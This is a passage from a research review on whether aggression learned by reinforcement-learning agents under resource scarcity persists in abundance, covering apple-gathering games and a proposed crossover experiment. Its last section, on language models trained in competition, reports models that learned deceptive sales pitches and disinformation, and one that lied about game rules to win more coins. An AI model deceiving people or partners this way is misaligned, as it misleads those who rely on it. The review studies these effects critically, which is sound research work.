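It is also unclear how much of the beam use was aggression. The rate counts every shot, including those that miss and those fired at nothing. Each shot delays a meal when apples are plentiful, but an agent that has to wait a long time for the next apple loses almost nothing by firing. Vahl and colleagues' foragers fought over food partly for this reason, and some of the extra firing in the scarce versions of Gathering could simply be what agents do while they wait.

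### Why larger networks fired more

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents and found that those with a higher discount factor ($\gamma$), which gives more weight to later rewards, learned to attack more readily. That makes sense because tagging brings a reward only later. An apple 25 steps away counts for 78 per cent of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 7 per cent at $\gamma = 0.9$.

However, the far-sighted agents stayed peaceful when apples were extremely abundant, because the apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its rival. This corresponds to the upper threshold in the ecological models.

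Larger networks also attacked more. A DeepMind blog post, quoted in Business Standard, said this held "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". The paper attributes this to the difficulty of tagging, which requires an agent to aim at a moving target, whereas collecting apples hardly depends on where the rival is. The default networks had only two layers of 32 units, so a lack of capacity was more likely to limit the harder skill. In Wolfpack, a hunting game in the same paper, cooperation was the harder skill, and larger networks cooperated more.

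A Q-learning agent stores its recent steps and learns from random samples of them. Storing more steps had the opposite effect and made agents use the beam less, probably because the extra practice improved their dodging more than their aim.

A low beam-use rate can therefore mean that attacking isn't worthwhile, or that the agent is bad at it. In a crossover test, an agent trained in abundance may never have learned to aim, so its failure to attack in scarcity would be weak evidence about its disposition.

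### Pairing policies with different histories

One part of the Gathering study was close to a crossover test. Leibo and colleagues took policies trained with abundant apples and short removals, which rarely used the beam, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals, which used it often. They paired these policies in every combination, one episode at a time, until the average rewards settled. They repeated this for each setting of respawn time and removal time, which gave a table of four payoffs per setting.

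| Payoff to the policy on the left | Against an abundance-trained policy | Against a scarcity-trained policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Abundance-trained policy** | $R$ = 3 | $S$ = 0 |
| **Scarcity-trained policy** | $T$ = 4 | $P$ = 1 |

The numbers are from a textbook prisoner's dilemma, not results from the game. A table counts as a social dilemma if two peaceful policies do better than two aggressive ones ($R > P$), better than a peaceful policy facing an aggressive one ($R > S$), and better than taking turns exploiting each other ($2R > T + S$). There must also be an incentive to attack, which can come from greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$), or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

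Most of the dilemmas that the researchers found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both greed and fear give an agent reason to be aggressive. Greed is a motive because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent that never shoots back gets none, which is why fear is also a motive.

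These pairings put policies with different training histories into the same environment, so carry-over could have been measured by counting the shots each policy fired where apples were plentiful. The paper instead reports payoffs, which don't show how a policy earned them. A scarcity-trained policy that earns more than an abundance-trained one in a rich field may be tagging its rival, or it may just reach the apples faster. The published plot also arranges the games by the strength of greed and fear, so a reader cannot tell which games had plentiful apples.

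Beam counts alone would also not have fully isolated the effect of scarcity, because the two groups of policies had trained with different removal times as well as different supplies of apples. If the scarcity-trained group had kept firing when apples were abundant, the cause could have been either the scarcity or the highly effective attacks it had experienced in training. A cleaner test would be to train both groups with the same removal time.

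### The commons game

Apples in Gathering grow back after a fixed time, so the agents cannot damage the supply. Julien Perolat, Leibo and colleagues built the commons game (later versions are called Harvest) for *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In this game agents can damage the supply, because a picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Twelve agents share one field, and a single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

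| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

The waits hold only if the neighbouring apples stay where they are. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there again until the episode ends and the field resets. The experimenters did not vary scarcity in the main run, and the agents themselves caused any shortage.

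Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents harvested so poorly that the field stayed full. They began by moving at random and gradually learned to head for dense patches. The beam brought them no benefit, so they quickly stopped using it.

By around episode 900, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the field early in each episode. In one typical episode from this phase, the apples ran out about halfway through. At the worst point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random.

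The harvest began to recover at around episode 1,500, after the agents had started fighting. They learned that when apples were very scarce, they could tag a rival and take apples the rival would otherwise have eaten. They then began to tag each other in progressively less scarce conditions too. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

The harvest recovered because tagged agents do not eat, so the apples lasted longer. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam and trained agents again, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode, and their harvests were considerably less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses the same game, attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint, and that explanation seems right.

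This complicates the question of harm, because in this game excluding others led to a larger total harvest than peace did, at least among agents that had no way to agree on limits. Exclusion also made the harvest unequal. In a version where only one of the twelve agents could use the beam, that agent took over a small territory, kept its stock of apples healthy and earned more than the others, which mostly depleted the apples elsewhere.

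Further experiments varied how easily agents could keep rivals out. On one map, walls divided the field into regions with a single entrance each. Other maps had the same apples in the same places, but more entrances or no walls. Rewards were more unequal where exclusion was easier, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps without walls. Brown's idea of economic defendability predicts this pattern. As with the doves in Barbados, the outcome depended on how easily the food could be defended, even when the amount of food stayed the same.

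### Did the agents keep a habit from the lean period?

The spread of tagging to richer fields could be a habit left over from the lean period, or tagging could have become profitable there too. If the attacks were only a habit, an agent that stopped tagging would earn more.

Perolat and colleagues have some evidence on this, although they collected it for another purpose. They formed groups with different numbers of taggers and non-taggers, using policies from different points in training, and compared what each kind earned. After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture. Tagging had become the dominant choice, which means an agent did better by tagging whatever the others did. The group would have collected the most with seven non-taggers, but any one of them could have gained by switching to tagging.

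The apples were also plentiful partly because tagging took some of the twelve agents out of play. A field can look full under those conditions and still hold far fewer apples than all twelve could eat, so the resource was still scarce by the definition used here. The no-beam experiment shows what happened when every agent could harvest at once.

Tagging as a best response to the other agents explains its spread fairly well, so we needn't assume the agents were stuck with a habit. But the evidence doesn't quite rule out a habit, because it compares whole policies. Suppose a policy gains 10 apples per episode by tagging when apples are scarce and loses 2 by tagging needlessly when they are plentiful. It still beats a policy that never tags by 8 apples. A policy that tagged only during scarcity would do better than both, but the comparison didn't include one.

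In the first phase, the agents learned not to use the beam in full fields. In the third phase, they used it even when fields were fairly full. By then their rivals had become expert harvesters who could strip a field in a few hundred steps. Removing an expert is worth much more than removing a novice, so attacking could be worthwhile in the third phase even if it was not in the first phase with the same number of apples. But the agents had also gone through severe scarcity between the two phases, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

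They would not be hard to separate. An experimenter could turn off learning in the mature agents, put them in a field too rich for twelve experts to exhaust, and count the tags. To test whether the lean period mattered, the experimenter could also train a second population in a field that is restocked whenever it runs low, so that these agents become expert harvesters without ever experiencing scarcity.

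Agents can also become aggressive because of the agents they train with. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a set of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. One of its bots often attacks other players and tries to take their resources. That bot got no special reward for attacking, but it trained alongside agents that earned a bonus for zapping others. In the commons game, newcomers who train with a population that has learned to tag for good reasons could become attackers in much the same way.

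### An attack that costs only time

Neither experiment reported the peaceful left-hand side of the dome, which the threshold model predicts will disappear when attackers lose nothing by attacking. Agents that use the beam do lose the apples they could have picked while chasing and aiming, but they lose very few when apples are scarce.

A simple model shows why this removes the lower threshold. Suppose apples appear at a rate of $a$ per step and two agents share them equally. Each agent can pick at most 0.5 per step. A tag takes $k = 5$ steps, in which the attacker picks nothing, and removes the rival for $n = 25$ steps. As long as there are no more apples than one agent could pick alone, the attacker's gain is

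$$n\,\frac{a}{2} - k\,\frac{a}{2} = \frac{a}{2}\,(n-k).$$

Both the benefit and the loss from tagging are proportional to $a$, so the net gain is positive for any supply above zero, provided that the removal lasts longer than the attack takes. If each tag also uses up a fixed number of apples, $c$, tagging is worthwhile only when $a$ is greater than $2c/(n-k)$, and the lower threshold returns.

| Apples per step ($a$) | Attacker's gain, time cost only | Attacker's gain, plus a price of 1 apple |
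|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

If an attack takes only time, attacking benefits the agent in every row except the richest. If the agent loses one apple per attack, it benefits only in the middle of the table. The same is true of an animal whose wounds take as long to heal when food is scarce as when it is plentiful.

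The risk of retaliation would not restore the threshold. If the rival shoots back, the attacker spends 25 steps out of play, but it loses only its share of the apples that grow in that time, and this loss also shrinks with the supply. Slow learning could produce some peace in extreme scarcity. In the poorest row, a tag gains a fifth of an apple on average, and an agent might take a very long time to learn from so small a benefit. Unlike a real threshold, this peace would tend to disappear with more training.

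The finding that agents fight more when apples are scarcer may therefore hold for software agents that can block or delay each other while giving up almost nothing. It should not be extended to agents that use up a substantial, fixed amount of a resource, such as limited computing power, in each attack.

Later versions of the commons game penalize attackers in different ways. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a version that removes a tagged agent for 50 steps and makes the attacker wait four steps before firing again, but takes no points from the attacker. The wait is another loss of time, so the argument above applies to it as well. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a variant called HarvestPatch, where each use of the beam takes a fixed 1 point from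 the attacker and 50 from the target. But this beam only fines the target, so it doesn't directly free any apples and is useful mainly for deterring overharvesting. A better test of whether trained agents show the dome would be to deduct a fixed number of points for each use of the original beam, then vary the supply of apples.

### What has followed since 2017

Few later studies vary how plentiful a resource is while training agents that can attack each other. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include some elements of such an experiment.

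*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents. The agents receive no reward, and their policies change only through inheritance. An agent that gathers enough resources can produce an offspring with a slightly altered copy of its neural network. A full-strength attack kills every agent in a small area in front of the attacker, which can then eat what the victims were carrying.

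When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage an attack does, so that one attack no longer killed a healthy agent, attacks became much less frequent. Halving it again made little difference. The weaker attacks also allowed the populations to grow, so more agents shared a fixed total of biomass, one of the resources they need. They still attacked less, so the effectiveness of an attack seems to have mattered more than crowding. In another comparison, agents that started life with less health and healed more slowly attacked less often. The researchers suspect that these agents had to concentrate on finding food while they were young.

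Every action in this world uses some energy, including an attack, whereas Gathering has no fixed penalty for attacking. The researchers also varied the food supply by changing how much biomass there was at the start and how fast it produced energy. They did this only in runs where agents could not attack, because they wanted to know when agents would learn to travel inland for food. Nobody has published an experiment that varies the food supply when agents can attack and each attack uses energy. The result is hard to predict because a victim's body is food, so killing might become more attractive when there is little else to eat.

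*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) examined something closer to a lasting disposition. Its simulated prey learn to move from scratch during their lifetimes but inherit what they find rewarding. One inherited number sets how pleasant or unpleasant a prey agent finds the sight of other prey. The researchers ran the simulation with food appearing at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 items per step. When food was scarcer, more prey inherited a dislike of seeing other prey, which led them to live alone.

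Because such a dislike is fixed at birth, an agent would carry it into a richer world. But it is a tendency to avoid others, not to attack them, and the prey had no means of attacking each other anyway. The worlds also differed in more than scarcity. With the least food there were about 18 predators on average, compared with 23 at the middle setting, so living in a group offered less protection. There were also slightly more prey (375 against 349), which left even less food for each.

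The comparison is also weaker because Kanagawa and Doya left out runs in which a population died out. This excluded one of six runs at the lowest food level and eight of thirteen at the highest. Their results for the highest food level therefore come from an unusual sample, the minority of runs in which the population survived.

Training can also worsen competition that involves no attacks. In Johnson's experiments, agents competed for access to a shared resource. When the resource was scarce, individual reinforcement learning and variety among the underlying AI models both made dangerous overloads more likely, while the formation of groups that he calls tribes reduced the risk.

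Other recent work on scarcity uses language models without training them further. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, including Leibo, 2026) varies the hidden rules of apple regrowth to test how well existing models adapt. *The Energy Society* (2026) halves the number of jobs available to a group of language-model agents. Both show how agents behave in an environment they have just entered, but neither can show how training under scarcity would affect them.

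In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) propose training agents in Neural MMO, a large game world where agents gather food and water and can fight. They would reward each agent partly for the success of others that share its simulated genes. They expect agents to help even distant relatives while resources are plentiful, then favour close relatives and perhaps attack the rest as the population grows and resources run short. So far they have tested the reward only in simple two-player games on networks, which do not simulate food scarcity.

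## Tests of trained agents outside their training conditions

Most experiments in which simulated agents learned to fight kept the agents in the world where they had trained. A few other studies have moved trained agents to worlds with different resources or partners. None measures whether aggression learned under scarcity carries over, but they show how to test for it and which other causes a test has to rule out.

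### Foragers in small test worlds

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let a population of agents evolve in a 200-by-400-cell grid. The agents received no reward. They used up energy over time, gained it by eating, and had offspring with slightly altered neural networks if they kept their energy high for long enough. Food mostly grew next to other food, as in the commons game. Food was abundant at first and became scarce as the population grew.

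After a million steps, the researchers took 50 agents and put each one alone in three small test worlds that started with different amounts of food. No food grew back. They divided each test into windows of 20 steps and measured greediness as

$$G = \frac{\text{windows in which the agent ate}}{\text{windows in which it had food in view}}.$$

Nine of the 50 agents were significantly greedier in the low-food world than in the high-food one. In the large world, such agents stayed beside patches of food and let them spread. The other 41 agents showed no significant difference between the test worlds and tended to travel in straight lines, eating whatever they came across. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, two or three of 50 agents would show a significant difference by chance, so some of the nine may be false positives, but probably not all.

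An agent's network did not change during its life, so the nine must have inherited a conditional policy, one that responds to the amount of food. The other 41 may have kept a fixed level of greediness from one world to the next, but we can't tell whether scarcity produced it, because no comparison group evolved in constant abundance.

Greediness also doesn't measure aggression. These agents could only move or stay still, and each was alone in its test world, so its eating deprived no other agent of food. $G$ can be a misleading measure of appetite too, because it depends on how often the agent has food in view. One item of food supplies enough energy for 40 steps, or two windows. An agent that always has food in view can therefore keep its energy steady by eating in half its windows, which gives $G = 0.5$. If it has food in view only half the time, it must eat in all of those windows, and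 $G$ rises to 1 although it eats no more than before.

Hamon and colleagues also let the agents reproduce in the test worlds, so competitors appeared after 20 steps. The average agent then ate more at every food level. In the high-food world, part of the increase was temporary, and the group later slowed down and spread out. This is scramble competition caused by added competitors rather than a smaller food supply.

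The evidence comes mainly from one population. Three of the five runs collapsed, and hardly any agents in the other surviving run learned to wait beside food. Testing more agents from the same population would not make up for the lack of other populations, and the same limit applies to the fly lines that kept their fighting style after a change of diet.

### Unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of games for testing agents with partners they have never met. A group first trains together in one game. Researchers then turn learning off and put members of the group into the same game with bots from a separately trained population. The group's members outnumber the bots in some tests and are the minority in others. Their score is their average reward.

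In two of the games, both versions of Territory, nine players claim pieces of a map and earn reward from the pieces they hold. A player can tag a rival, which removes the rival for the rest of the episode and frees its land. Two hits on a piece of land destroy it permanently. In Territory: Rooms, each player starts in a separate room, so they can easily divide the map peacefully.

The bots for Territory: Rooms, like the aggressive bot in *Melting Pot 2.0* (a later version of this set of games), trained alongside agents that got a bonus for attacking, but got no such bonus themselves. Leibo and colleagues describe them as "fairly aggressive", though still mainly interested in claiming land. They stayed aggressive when they met agents from outside their training group, which is some evidence that a policy can remain aggressive with unfamiliar agents. The evidence is informal because the researchers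 wanted aggressive opponents and published no count of attacks. They also did not compare these bots with others trained alongside peaceful agents.

The rewards give some idea of how much the training partners matter. The agents in this table all used the same learning algorithm.

| Training | Company in the test | Average reward |
|---|---|---:|
| With each other | Each other | 236 |
| With each other | Seven familiar agents and one aggressive bot | 186 |
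| With each other | Eight aggressive bots | 27 |
| With the eight aggressive bots | The same eight bots | 273 |

An agent trained against the aggressive bots earned ten times as much among them as one that was not. The researchers suggest that a good strategy against these bots is to wait for them to fight each other, then invade the land the losers leave. Aggressive opponents can therefore make it profitable to exploit others, even if the supply of land is the same.

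This is a problem for any experiment on scarcity. Agents that train together in a poor field learn to fight, so each of them also trains among fighters. Suppose an experimenter could set the food supply and the partners separately, then test everyone in a rich field with the same opponents. These invented numbers show attacks per 100 meetings:

| | Peaceful partners in training | Aggressive partners in training |
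|---|---:|---:|
| **Trained in scarcity** | 5 | 30 |
| **Trained in abundance** | 4 | 28 |

Scarcity adds only one or two attacks when an agent's training partners stay the same. In an ordinary experiment, researchers would compare agents trained in scarcity among fighters with agents trained in abundance among peaceful partners, and would attribute the gap of 26 attacks to scarcity. Scarcity may have made the partners hostile, but an agent could also acquire the habit of attacking in abundance if its partners were hostile for some other reason.

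The other agents in a test can also make its results hard to interpret. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), simulated cooperators learned to move towards richer patches and so formed clusters. A measure of clustering was 24.7 when only the cooperators had learned, but 7.9 when the defectors had learned too. The difference could come from what the cooperators had learned, how the trained defectors behaved during the test, or both.

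One scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* comes close to testing a trained agent in abundance. The agent enters a Territory map with eight bots that do nothing, so it has land meant for nine players to itself. If it tagged the bots anyway, that might be a sign that aggression had carried over from training. The standard score would not reveal this because it counts only reward, and an agent that removes the bots and one that ignores them could both score well. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of a public contest based on Melting Pot, uses the same kind of score.

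### Skilled pursuit of the wrong aim

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may perform badly. It may also remain skilful but pursue something that no longer earns reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained with a coin in a fixed place. When the researchers move the coin, the agent may travel competently to the old place. An agent trained under scarcity would be making the same kind of mistake if it hunted down rivals when resources were plentiful, even though doing so reduced its own reward.

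Researchers now have partial remedies. The usual one is to vary the training environments at random and maximise the average score, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that this can still leave the agent with the wrong aim. Suppose one training episode in 100 has abundant resources, and needless attacks lose an agent 4 points there. The average loss is only 0.04 points per episode, so training may never correct the behaviour. The alternative is to look for and train on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which here would be the abundant ones. In the paper's experiments, methods of this kind were more robust but did not always find the intended policy.

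*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether agents keep an earlier goal after training on a new one. The study trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. When later given pairs of objects to choose from, the agents still favoured the colour and shape of their first target, even if the second target had neither. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

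A statistical model that ignored the order of the two stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that used it, while a model that considered only the last stage did clearly worse.

This makes carry-over from scarcity more plausible, but agents in the second stage lost nothing by continuing to value the first object, because it was no longer in the maze. By contrast, an agent that keeps attacking in a rich field loses time or reward, and further training can correct that. Brown and Young also used only one learning algorithm and trained each agent once, and their agents did not compete with each other.

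### When later training fails to undo early training

Further training sometimes does not correct an early mistake, even when the agent keeps losing reward. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let the agent collect 100 steps of experience, updated its network 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent still had not recovered.

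No developer would train an agent that way, but milder versions of the problem appeared with less extreme settings. In one case, the researchers gave a failing agent's stored experience to a new network, which learned quickly. The experience was good enough to learn from, so the problem was in the old network. Periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers, while keeping the stored experience, improved average performance on standard tests.

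These results concern skills, such as a robot's ability to learn to run, rather than dispositions. They matter here because an agent trained under scarcity might keep attacking when resources are abundant only because its network has become bad at learning anything new. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have largely stopped attributing such failures to overfitting to early data and now look for measurable faults in the network, such as units that have stopped responding.

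Early training can also have effects that don't show up in the final training environment. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify images, using wrong labels or only part of the data for the first 1,000 passes and the full, correct set for the remaining 1,500. The networks ended up almost as accurate as normal on the training images, but clearly worse on new ones. In reinforcement learning, periodically training a fresh network to copy the old one's behaviour improved performance on unfamiliar levels of several games. Agents trained under scarcity might therefore learn to behave peacefully in one resource-rich environment and still behave differently from other agents in the next.

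### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run a full crossover test of aggression in trained agents. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* came close with its cross-pairings but does not report the agents' beam use in them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) tests learned rules for allocating a shared resource when the size of the resource pools changes, but those rules distribute the resource and do not compete for it.

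The experiment would not need a complicated world. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, argues that a small family of environments can tell us more than a large collection, provided that researchers vary one factor at a time and hold the others fixed. A version of Gathering would do, with apples that grow back at a set rate however many the agents eat. The experimenter would vary four things in training:

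- **Supply.** Apples grow back slowly or quickly. In the rich field there must be more than all the agents could pick with nobody out of play. Pilot runs should cover a wider range, because two levels can miss a dome.
- **Attack cost.** A tag takes only time, or it also takes a fixed number of points from the attacker.
- **Partner aggression.** The agents train with bots whose policies are fixed, either peaceful or aggressive, so that scarcity cannot change the partners.
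- **Reward.** Each agent scores its own apples, or its own apples minus the others' average.

Two settings of each factor give 16 training conditions, and ten runs of each condition give 160 trained populations. The number of agents and the time a tagged agent spends out of play should be the same in every condition. Every agent should also practise hitting moving targets that are not agents, so that poor aim is not mistaken for peacefulness. A few extra populations should learn together, as is usual, because training against fixed bots cannot show how agents make one another hostile.

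Every population would then face the same opponents in both the poor field and the rich one, with learning turned off. The main measure should be tags per meeting with a rival in range. The experimenter should count missed shots and retaliatory attacks separately, and report how much individuals vary and how much reward the attacks gain or lose. Rerunning the test with the beam disabled would help estimate that effect on reward.

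The agents should then resume learning in the rich field. Experimenters should report how many steps pass before the scarcity-trained agents attack no more than the abundance-trained ones. Some groups should move to the rich field together, while other agents should each join a peaceful group alone. The table lists the evidence that would point to each cause if aggression carried over.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
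|---|---|
| No experience of abundance | Adding a few rich episodes to training removes the aggression |
| Hostile company | Agents trained with aggressive bots attack more, whatever the supply was |
| Relative reward | Agents scored against others attack more, whatever the supply was |
| A group stuck in conflict | Groups that switch together keep fighting, but agents that move singly stop |
| A network that learns poorly | The agents are also slow to learn a harmless new task |
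| Scarcity itself | Scarcity-trained agents attack more even with the same partners, scoring and attack cost |

More than one of these could be true at once. For example, scarcity might matter only when attacks carry no penalty, in which case the gap between scarcity-trained and abundance-trained agents would disappear when agents lose points for each tag. Once the two groups behave alike in the rich field, the experimenter should test them again in a rich field with an unfamiliar layout, in case the difference has only become harder to see.

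## Language models trained in competition

With language models, unlike the agents in the apple games, researchers can test whether hostility spreads to unrelated tasks. Several groups have trained language models in competitive or mixed settings since 2025. None compared models trained with a scarce resource against models trained with plenty of it, so their experiments cannot show what scarcity does. The experiments provide more evidence about relative reward and about plain self-interest, in which a model earns reward only for its own payoff.

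The agents in Gathering began with random moves, whereas a chat model has already learned from earlier training to be helpful and fairly cooperative. Competition can therefore weaken those habits as well as teach harmful ones.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news articles. Training worked as follows:

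1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, give their thoughts on the two messages and choose one.
3. The model trains on the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message. The other message is discarded.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for false or harmful content.

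The paper's summary reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation. In each pair, the two figures come from different training runs. The table shows each gain beside the change in behaviour from the same run. An audience that saw no difference between the trained and untrained models would choose the trained one half the time.

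| Task, model and method | Audience chose the trained model | Misleading messages before training | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales, Llama, basic | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen, basic | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
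| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, and even that is doubtful. GPT-4o checked each model's 1,024 pitches three times, and flagged 18, 26 and 26 from the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained model. Most of the rise therefore comes from the untrained model's one low count of 18.

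Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence. GPT-4o flagged about 17 of 1,024 posts before training and about 49 afterwards, and repeated checks gave similar counts. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. But Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements still became more common on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not. The effect evidently depends on what the audience likes. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

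The models made false claims despite instructions to remain truthful throughout. One sales pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Such an instruction has little effect if training then favours whichever message the audience prefers and the audience cannot check the facts.

The experiment could not show whether scarcity caused these changes, because it never varied scarcity. Each simulated person could choose only one message, and there were always two messages and 20 people. The reward was relative, since the model learned from a message only if it beat another one. However, the other message came from the same model, and the model could not harm a rival. It gained by misleading the audience, which is exploitation but not spite. A seller without competitors can also gain by exaggerating, so a useful test would have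 simulated customers rate each pitch on its own. If deception rose just as much, competition would not explain the increase.

### Reward for one's own payoff

Models can become greedy without any reward for beating others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) rewarded each model only for its own payoff in games where two players could both gain by cooperating. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B so that the models would not just recall the famous game. Models from several families at first cooperated more than a purely greedy player would, but drifted into constant defection during training.

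In another game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their demands.

If all ten coins go to the player who values them more, the pair earns 100 points, an average of 50 each because the player with the higher value changes from round to round. If both demand everything, each gets five coins and the pair earns $5 \times 10 + 5 \times 1 = 55$ points, an average of 27.5 each. The models learned to demand everything and averaged 27.5 points.

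Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' points. These models learned to share and averaged 49.9 points. The number of coins was the same, so the change from cooperation to greed came from rewarding each player for its own payoff, not from a change in scarcity. But greedy models exploited the sharing ones, averaging 50.6 points to their 17.5.

Scarcity may still have been a necessary condition. If there were 20 coins and each player could use only ten, demanding ten would harm no one. Nobody has tested how the greedy models would behave in this version. A model that demanded all 20, including coins it could not use, would show that greedy behavior learned under scarcity can persist when there is enough for everyone.

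The greedy models were honest about their hands when they trained against copies of themselves. But a model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, went along with this. Lying is probably useless against an opponent that demands everything anyway, but it can win more coins from one that gives in. Training against a trusting partner can therefore teach a model to deceive, just as training against a hostile partner can teach an agent to attack.

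### Advantage Alignment

To counter the drift into greed, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which trains a model to cooperate with partners that treat it well and to stop cooperating with those that don't. It uses a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average result from that point. Standard training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment changes this in four steps:

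1. For each move, work out the advantage for the model itself, $A^1_t$, and for the other player, $A^2_t$.
2. Add up the model's own advantages from earlier moves, counting older ones less. A positive sum means that the game has been going well for the model.
3. Multiply that sum by the other player's advantage from the present move.
4. Add the result to the model's own advantage, and make the move more or less likely accordingly.

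In symbols, the weight on a move at step $t$ is

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose sharing has an advantage of −1 for the model and +3 for its partner, while grabbing has an advantage of +1 for the model and −3 for its partner. The table gives the weights with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set to 1 for simplicity.

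| Move | Standard training | Earlier advantages sum to +1 | Earlier advantages sum to −1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share | −1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Grab | +1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Standard training always favours grabbing. With the extra term, training favours sharing if the model has been doing well and grabbing if it has been doing badly. Over many games this produces something like tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move.

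Models trained this way averaged 41.6 points with copies of themselves in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy models they lost only slightly, scoring 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0. In a separate comparison on the prisoner's dilemma, the average reward per round was 2.96 with the extra term and 1.0 without it. A new model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate, because grabbing no longer earned it a higher reward.

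These models took more than their share from partners that always cooperated. The method is also unreliable. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy models, and all three runs on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, broke down and produced garbled output. Training also requires access to the other player's advantages, which a company would not normally have if a competitor owned that player.

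If everyone faces the same shortage, training should not make such a model hostile just because the shortage worsens its results. The researchers calculate each advantage by comparing games that share the same random conditions, so a game with a shortage would count as a bad result only if the model did worse than in other games with the same shortage.

### What the opponent and the reward teach

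A study of simulated markets tested the influence of the training opponent more directly. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, rewarded small language models for their own present and future profits in a game where two firms set prices. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-0.6B against different rivals:

| Rival in training | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed markup to its costs and ignore the rival's price |
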